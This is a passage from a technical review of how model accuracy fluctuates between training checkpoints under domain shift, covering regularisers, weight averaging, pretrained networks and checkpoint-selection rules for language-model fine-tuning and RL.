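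On PACS, Cho and colleagues tried replacing F with a frozen teacher, the large pretrained image network RegNetY-16GF. The teacher reduced the fluctuation more than PEER did, but target accuracy was 56.50 per cent, below PEER's 59.42 and slightly above the 55.59 from random augmentation alone. They think the frozen teacher limited how much the model learned from new augmented images.

The PEER ablation suggests another explanation for PEER's lead over the fixed teacher. Without averaging, PEER scored 55.25 per cent on PACS, below the 56.50 per cent from the run with a fixed teacher. The description of that run suggests that it also used no averaging. If so, the fixed teacher was the better regulariser, and PEER's lead came from combining its feature term with averaging. Averaging snapshots from a run with a fixed teacher would test this.

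On Digits, RegNetY-16GF did badly on the target domains and could not guide the smaller model. Cho and colleagues therefore trained a teacher on the source and target domains together, although domain generalisation is supposed to exclude target data from training. This teacher again steadied target accuracy slightly more than PEER did, but PEER was still more accurate.

They also object to teachers in principle, because a teacher trained on far more data breaks the rule that only one source domain is available, and anyone who has a good teacher could install it instead. The first objection is partly a matter of degree, since their own networks for PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS also rely on outside data by starting from ImageNet weights. As for the second, installing the teacher may be impractical if it is too large for the camera.

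The comparison shows why a developer should not aim only to reduce the swings. A very large feature penalty would keep the model from changing much during training, so its accuracy would fluctuate very little whether or not the model was any good.

### Pulling features together

Other regularisers act on the features without a second network. SelfReg, by Kim and colleagues, pulls together the features of images from the same class, whatever their domain. Its simplest term is

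(1/N) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − h(zⱼ)‖²,

where zᵢ holds the features of image i in a batch of N images, j is a random image of the same class, and h is a small extra network. A coyote at one camera location should then have much the same features as a coyote at another. SelfReg applies similar terms to the class scores. Kim and colleagues found that these terms came to dominate the loss after the early part of training, so they multiply them by the classification loss whenever that loss is below 1.

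For each PACS target, the table shows the mean accuracy and standard deviation of 20 ResNet-18 models before weight averaging was added.

| Training | Sketches | Mean of the four targets |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.33 ± 2.8 | 81.12 ± 0.8 |
| Terms on class scores only | 75.71 ± 1.3 | 82.62 ± 0.5 |
| Full SelfReg loss | 76.81 ± 1.2 | 83.05 ± 0.5 |

The regulariser more than halved the spread in accuracy between runs on sketches, and most of that reduction came from the terms on class scores. Kim and colleagues used source validation to choose the checkpoint from each run, so the spread could have come from large swings within runs, differences between the runs as a whole, or both. The final accuracies are not enough to separate these causes.

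*On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021) adds a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how fast the features change as the image changes. Without the penalty, the size of this matrix started large and shrank slowly during training. Adding the penalty raised accuracy on unseen domains by 3 to 5 per cent. The paper's training curves track only the size of the matrix and the loss that aligns the source domains, so they don't show whether accuracy on unseen domains jumps between checkpoints.

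### Training for flat minima

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes the optimiser's step. It first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖),

where g is the gradient at w and η is the learning rate. Each step therefore needs two gradient computations. If sharp minima cause the swings, SAM should reduce them.

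SAM may not help with weights that the source data barely constrain. Suppose training adjusts both weights in the earlier linear classifier's score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. At w₁ = 1, the source gradient is about −0.27 for w₁ and at most 0.0027 in size for w₂. SAM's trial move is therefore at least a hundred times longer along w₁ than along w₂, so it hardly tests changes in w₂, which can make target accuracy collapse.

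SAM had mixed effects on final accuracy in the SWAD experiments. The SWAD team suggested that weights vary less during a SAM run. If so, target accuracy might also be steadier, though smaller weight changes do not guarantee this. In *Single-Domain Generalization via Path Flatness-Aware Optimization of Loss Landscapes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues extend flatness-seeking training to a single source domain, where most earlier methods relied on augmentation and style transfer. A direct test of SAM as a remedy would run SAM and ERM from the same starting weights and compare their regret and mean total variation on the target.

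### Penalties for differences between source domains

Invariance penalties use the domain labels. VREx adds the variance of the losses across the source domains to their mean:

R̄ + β Var(R₁, …, R_E),

where Rᵢ is the loss on source domain i, E is the number of source domains and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one model has losses of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 at three camera locations, and another has 0.32 at each. ERM prefers the first, with a mean of 0.30. With β = 10, VREx gives the first model a total of about 0.37 and the second 0.32, so it prefers the second. IRM penalises features for which the best classifier differs between domains.

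Both penalties target shortcuts, such as a background that predicts the animal better at one location than at another. They could slow a decline in target accuracy as the model relies more on a shortcut. But they do nothing about a cue absent from every source domain. In the linear example, changing w₂ barely alters the loss in any source domain, so it barely alters the variance of those losses.

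On average, neither penalty improved final accuracy in the DomainBed results that Kim and colleagues list, all with source validation.

| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 46.4 ± 0.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 33.6 ± 2.9 |
| Mean of seven | 66.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 |

The margins describe differences between repetitions of the whole search, not swings within a run. On DomainNet they are more than twenty times as large for the two penalties, IRM and VREx, as for ERM. *DSP-Reg* (2026), which presents a newer regulariser, still relies on the same comparison, since its OfficeHome averages for IRM and VREx are identical to those in the table. Meanwhile, the ERM baseline has improved. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) note that well-tuned ERM can outperform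 most more complex methods, and argue that earlier studies tuned too few aspects of it.

Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that VREx needs more careful tuning than ERM. Averaged over all the hyperparameter settings they compared, VREx scored 57.6 per cent on OfficeHome and 40.5 per cent on TerraIncognita, while ERM scored 65.8 and 46.2 per cent. In the previous table, where a search chose among settings, the two methods scored almost the same on both benchmarks.

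A developer who trains with VREx could also use its penalty to choose a checkpoint. Liu and colleagues tried this with two rules modelled on PAIR, a method that scores models by both their ordinary loss and their invariance penalty. The rule that first filters checkpoints by validation accuracy matched source validation on OfficeHome, did 0.2 points better on PACS and did 0.4 points worse on TerraIncognita. The other rule did worse than source validation on all three, by 7.4, 9.7 and 1.8 points respectively. The penalty therefore seems to add little to selection by accuracy.

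The full set of 540 runs includes ERM, IRM and VREx, so it could show whether invariance penalties reduce the swings. Liu and colleagues report how each method's mean target accuracy changed when their reliability rule replaced source validation. On the three benchmarks, the change ranged from −0.69 to +0.53 points for ERM, from −0.30 to +0.28 for IRM and from +0.03 to +0.53 for VREx. These means are weak evidence about the swings because large gains and losses in individual runs can cancel out. Also, if the reliability rule often picks the same checkpoint as source validation, the mean will change little however much accuracy fluctuates. Computing mean total variation and regret from each run's late checkpoints would answer the question directly.

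## Large pretrained models and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from ResNet-50 and smaller networks. Networks with broader pretraining are usually more accurate on unseen domains, but their accuracy could still swing between checkpoints, and the remedies might not work as well on them.

### Three pretrained image networks

Arpit and colleagues repeated their DomainBed experiments with two other networks. ResNeXt-50 has about as many parameters as ResNet-50 (25 million), but it was pretrained on a billion Instagram images as well as ImageNet. RegNetY-16GF has 81 million parameters and was pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. The table shows mean target accuracy over the five benchmarks.

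| Network | ERM | Moving average | Gain | Six runs, plain ensemble | Six runs, ensemble of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.0 | 66.5 | 2.5 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 67.7 | 71.6 | 3.9 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 70.6 | 75.6 | 5.0 | 74.7 | 76.6 |

The gain from weight averaging doubled with the better networks, although they had fewer errors left to remove. Averaging removed 7 per cent of ERM's errors with ResNet-50 and 17 per cent with RegNetY-16GF. With both newer networks, one averaged run beat a plain ensemble of six runs. SWAD gained 5.2 points over ERM in other RegNetY-16GF runs that Arpit and colleagues cite, so the larger gain does not depend on one averaging procedure.

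Most of the increase came from OfficeHome, where the gain rose from 4.0 to 8.2 points, and DomainNet, where it rose from 2.4 to 6.9. The three gains on TerraIncognita were 2.0, 1.9 and 4.1 points. Averaging keeps a model nearer to its pretrained weights, which may help more when those weights come from broader pretraining. But a comparison of three networks can't separate the effects of size, architecture and pretraining data, and the final accuracies don't show whether the larger networks' accuracy swings less during training.

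Instagram may contain pictures much like those in the target domains, so *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* left the largest web collections out of its main comparison. It fine-tuned 100 networks, ranging from 3 million to 600 million parameters. Large vision transformers trained with ERM beat the best published ResNet-50 results from any algorithm by 4.7 points on VLCS and 22.7 on OfficeHome. A biologist still using ResNet-50 might therefore gain more from a better pretrained network than from any rule for choosing checkpoints.

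The same study found that source and target accuracy were highly correlated among models with high source accuracy, so source validation could select nearly the best of them. This result applies to choosing between networks and settings, not between late checkpoints of one run.

### Late swings in language-model pretraining

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then measure its performance on *downstream tasks* such as answering exam questions. Nishida and colleagues tracked seven models, with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, during pretraining on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and computer code. They tested hundreds of checkpoints per model, giving four worked examples with each question.

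The 13-billion-parameter model improved over the long run, but its scores kept rising and falling until the end of training in eight of the nine task categories, all except machine translation. Its answers to many individual questions alternated between right and wrong long after the early phase of training.

Nishida and colleagues found that mean total variation, the average change in score between consecutive checkpoints, did not consistently fall as models got larger. They measured it on multiple-choice questions, exams and tests of whether one sentence implies another. The amount by which the outputs themselves changed did not consistently fall with size either. The comparison is slightly uneven because the three largest models trained on batches twice as big, so their checkpoints, also 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, were separated by twice as much text.

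In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) also report late swings. The score of a one-billion-parameter model on the science questions of ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points during its last 30 checkpoints. They also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with larger swings between late checkpoints also had larger differences between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer with only one run can therefore use its late checkpoints to see which benchmarks are noisy.

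Some of the noise comes from scoring each answer as right or wrong. Heineman and colleagues instead measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the ratio of differences between models to noise between checkpoints from 1.2 to 7.0.

Neither study tests a controlled domain shift. The downstream tasks differ from next-token prediction, but the pretraining text may contain similar material. The studies also have no source accuracy to compare with accuracy on an unseen domain. They show that scores still fluctuate in larger models, but they don't measure how much accuracy a developer would lose on a new domain by choosing the wrong checkpoint.

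### What averaging over a window can smooth

Nishida and colleagues tried two remedies. The first averages the weights of the latest 2 to 20 checkpoints. The second takes a majority vote among those checkpoints, which works only for questions with a few fixed answers.

Let Lₜ be the score at checkpoint t, and let L̄ₜ be the mean of the latest n scores. If the checkpoints' weights are close together, the model with averaged weights scores approximately L̄ₜ. Nishida and colleagues then use the inequality

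|L̄ₜ₊₁ − L̄ₜ| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ |Lᵢ₊₁ − Lᵢ|, with i from t − n + 1 to t,

to conclude that averaging can't increase mean total variation, apart from small effects at the ends of the run. That bound would still hold if averaging did nothing. A sharper result follows from the fact that successive windows share all their scores except the newest and the one that drops out:

L̄ₜ₊₁ − L̄ₜ = (Lₜ₊₁ − Lₜ₋ₙ₊₁)/n.

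If late scores stay within a range of 5 points, the mean of 20 scores can change by at most 0.25 points from one checkpoint to the next. A made-up run with n = 3 shows the difference between the two results.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 46 | 51 | 47 | 52 | 45 |
| Mean of the latest three | – | – | 49 | 48 | 50 | 48 |

At checkpoint 6, a score of 45 replaces one of 51, so the mean falls by 6/3 = 2 points. The inequality's upper bound on this change is 5.3 points. Over the whole run, mean total variation falls from 5.0 to 1.7 points.

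The 13-billion-parameter model's scores varied nearly as widely after averaging as before. Over the last fifth of its checkpoints, the standard deviation of its overall score fell from 0.6 points to between 0.4 and 0.5, and the mean rose from 47.7 to about 48. If the scores had varied independently, averaging 20 of them would have cut the standard deviation to 0.13.

These results are compatible, because small steps in the same direction can add up. A window of 20 checkpoints covers about 20,000 training steps, while the last fifth of the run covers about 99,000. Averaging over the window would leave most of a climb or swing that lasts 50,000 steps. The developer can worry less about choosing between neighbouring checkpoints, but checkpoints far apart may still differ.

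The bound does not apply to voting, although Nishida and colleagues treat a majority vote as if it scored the average of its members. Suppose three checkpoints each answer a different one of three questions correctly, and the two that miss a question give the same wrong answer. Each checkpoint scores one third, but the majority vote is wrong on every question. In the experiments, voting steadied individual answers more than weight averaging did, but weight averaging raised the mean score more.

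Averaging the last checkpoints of pretraining has also given mixed results. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released model that is the weighted mean of its last six checkpoints, and reports that such merging consistently beat every individual checkpoint in the window. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes several such merges, none of which was uniformly better than the checkpoint already selected. Those merges followed annealing, a final phase in which developers usually lower the learning rate. If the rate fell in this case too, the last checkpoints may have been too similar for averaging to help much.

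### One hundred copies of BERT

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a narrower task, which makes it easier to test a known shift. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early example in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may imply the second, contradict it or do neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

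All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new MNLI pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, where simple word-matching often fails. For example, "the lawyer visited the doctor" does not imply "the doctor visited the lawyer". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. The models were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories of HANS, so testing on HANS exposed one particular weakness that could not be detected from MNLI accuracy.

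Merging such runs by averaging their weights may produce a poor model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work in which Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did well on these pairs and those that failed occupied separate low-loss regions, and averaging across such regions can hurt performance. The output layers also started from different weights, which Ramé and colleagues found could spoil a merge of image networks.

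In a test without domain shift, the larger of two BERT models varied more between fine-tuning runs. Jordan fine-tuned each model 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of test error was 0.80 points for the base model and 2.24 for the large one. After he removed the variation due to chance in the choice of test examples, the figures were 0.21 and 2.08.

The random seed can still greatly affect results in recent fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning updates a language model by rewarding good answers, but the software that generates those answers can assign them slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares corrections for this mismatch in a model trained on GSM8K and tested on science and code. Over three seeds, accuracy on ARC Challenge was 72.90 ± 0.65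 per cent without correction and 67.49 ± 5.67 per cent with the exact ratio correction. With another correction, IcePop, accuracy over all five benchmarks varied by only 0.09 points.

### Checkpoints during fine-tuning

The BERT runs were compared only after training. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tracked accuracy under a known shift at each checkpoint. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to combine four playing cards into a formula equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the shifted test.

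The first stage was *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce worked answers. Jin and colleagues then ran RL from each SFT checkpoint. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent.

| SFT checkpoint | Original rule | Changed rule | Changed rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.09 | 19.67 | 16.67 |
| 500 | 32.05 | 15.38 | 18.38 |
| 800 | 46.58 | 14.10 | 19.67 |
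| 1,100 | 57.26 | 13.68 | 16.24 |
| 1,300 | 60.70 | 17.95 | 8.55 |
| 1,400 | 64.10 | 13.25 | 9.83 |
| 1,600 | 67.52 | 12.82 | 9.83 |

Across all 16 SFT checkpoints before RL, the rank correlation between accuracy on the original rule and accuracy on the changed rule is about −0.55. Choosing by accuracy on the original rule selects the last checkpoint, whose accuracy on the changed rule is 6.8 points below that of the first checkpoint and 5.1 points below the best of the last six. But the first checkpoint would hardly be useful, because it solves only a fifth of the original puzzles.

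The swings are less certain than the downward trend. The test has 234 puzzles, so the fall of 4.7 points from checkpoint 1,300 to checkpoint 1,400 is a net loss of 11 puzzles. If 26 puzzles became wrong and 15 became right, the paired standard error would be 2.7 points. Even the fall from the first checkpoint to the last is about two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent.

The choice of SFT checkpoint also affected how RL changed accuracy. RL raised accuracy on the changed rule by 2.1 to 5.6 points when it started from checkpoints 500 to 1,100, but lowered it by 3.0 to 9.4 points when it started from checkpoints 1,200 to 1,600. A developer who evaluates only the final model could blame RL for a problem caused by a poor choice of SFT checkpoint.

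Loss would have been misleading even with labels from the target. In another run, with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, loss on the changed rule began to rise after checkpoint 50, but accuracy kept improving until about checkpoint 140. Jin and colleagues explain that the model gave the face cards their old values more often, which raised the loss, but when it used the new values, it found correct formulas more often.

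Early stopping isn't a general answer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), models were trained on worked mathematics, and their accuracy in other areas often dipped and then recovered. Granite-4.1-8B showed this pattern clearly, while Gemma3-27B's accuracy was noisier and improved late in training. A developer who stopped during the dip would wrongly conclude that the training had harmed the model outside mathematics. The card game may behave differently because learning the original rule more firmly conflicts directly with the changed rule.

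RL has also produced steadier gains. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that RL after SFT raised out-of-distribution accuracy on DNA tasks by about 5 points, mostly in the first few epochs. On protein tasks, F-max (a score from 0 to 1) rose by about 0.08 between the first RL checkpoint and the best one. The protein experiment used a single seed, and choosing the best checkpoint by its test score somewhat overstates the gain.

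### Selection rules for reinforcement learning

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, tested ways to choose a checkpoint without the target benchmarks. Their rule uses records that RL already produces:

1. Take all the training questions from the steps just before a checkpoint, 100 steps in the main experiment.
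2. For each question, compute how uncertain the model was, from the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its own answers.
3. Keep a small percentage of the questions, those with the highest uncertainty, and average the rewards earned on them.
4. Choose the checkpoint with the highest average.

They trained three models with up to a billion parameters on GSM8K and saved ten checkpoints per run. They then tested the chosen checkpoints on four harder sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the mean accuracy over the four sets and three seeds.

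| Model | Highest validation reward | Last checkpoint | Uncertainty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.3 | 40.5 | 41.5 |
| Falcon3-1B | 6.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 |

On average, the uncertainty rule was 0.8 points better than validation and 0.7 points better than taking the last checkpoint. About half of its lead over validation comes from AMC 2023, which has only 50 problems and gave widely varying results between seeds, so the advantage is uncertain. Validation did no better overall than taking the last checkpoint, although it required extra computation to test every checkpoint.

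Selection on the test set still occurs in this field. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026), which proposes an RL method for language models, reports the best observed checkpoint for each task in its main results. It also tests the final checkpoints to check how much the results depend on that choice. Other papers could easily include the same comparison.

### Remedies tested on language models

Weight averaging has the most evidence, but little of it concerns unseen domains. The closest study, *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on mathematics. Early checkpoints kept more out-of-distribution accuracy, while late ones did better on familiar problems. Merging the weights from epochs 3 and 10 gave higher single-attempt accuracy than any individual checkpoint. A moving average that starts near the beginning of fine-tuning would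 also retain some influence from the early weights, but these studies don't test one under a controlled shift.

Jin and colleagues tested a change to training that removes the part of each update that would alter a weight matrix's strongest directions, as measured by its singular values. In their card-game test, this raised mean accuracy on the changed rule over the last five checkpoints from 5.7 to 8.5 per cent, and accuracy on the original rule from 69.0 to 71.0. The gain on the changed rule is only six or seven puzzles, and they call the method preliminary.

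None of these language-model studies tests the reliability rule of Liu and colleagues, or a rule like EnsV that chooses checkpoints by their agreement on unlabelled target questions. Agreement would be easy to compute for multiple-choice questions. It would suit the card puzzles less well because several formulas can be correct, but a program can check each formula without labels.
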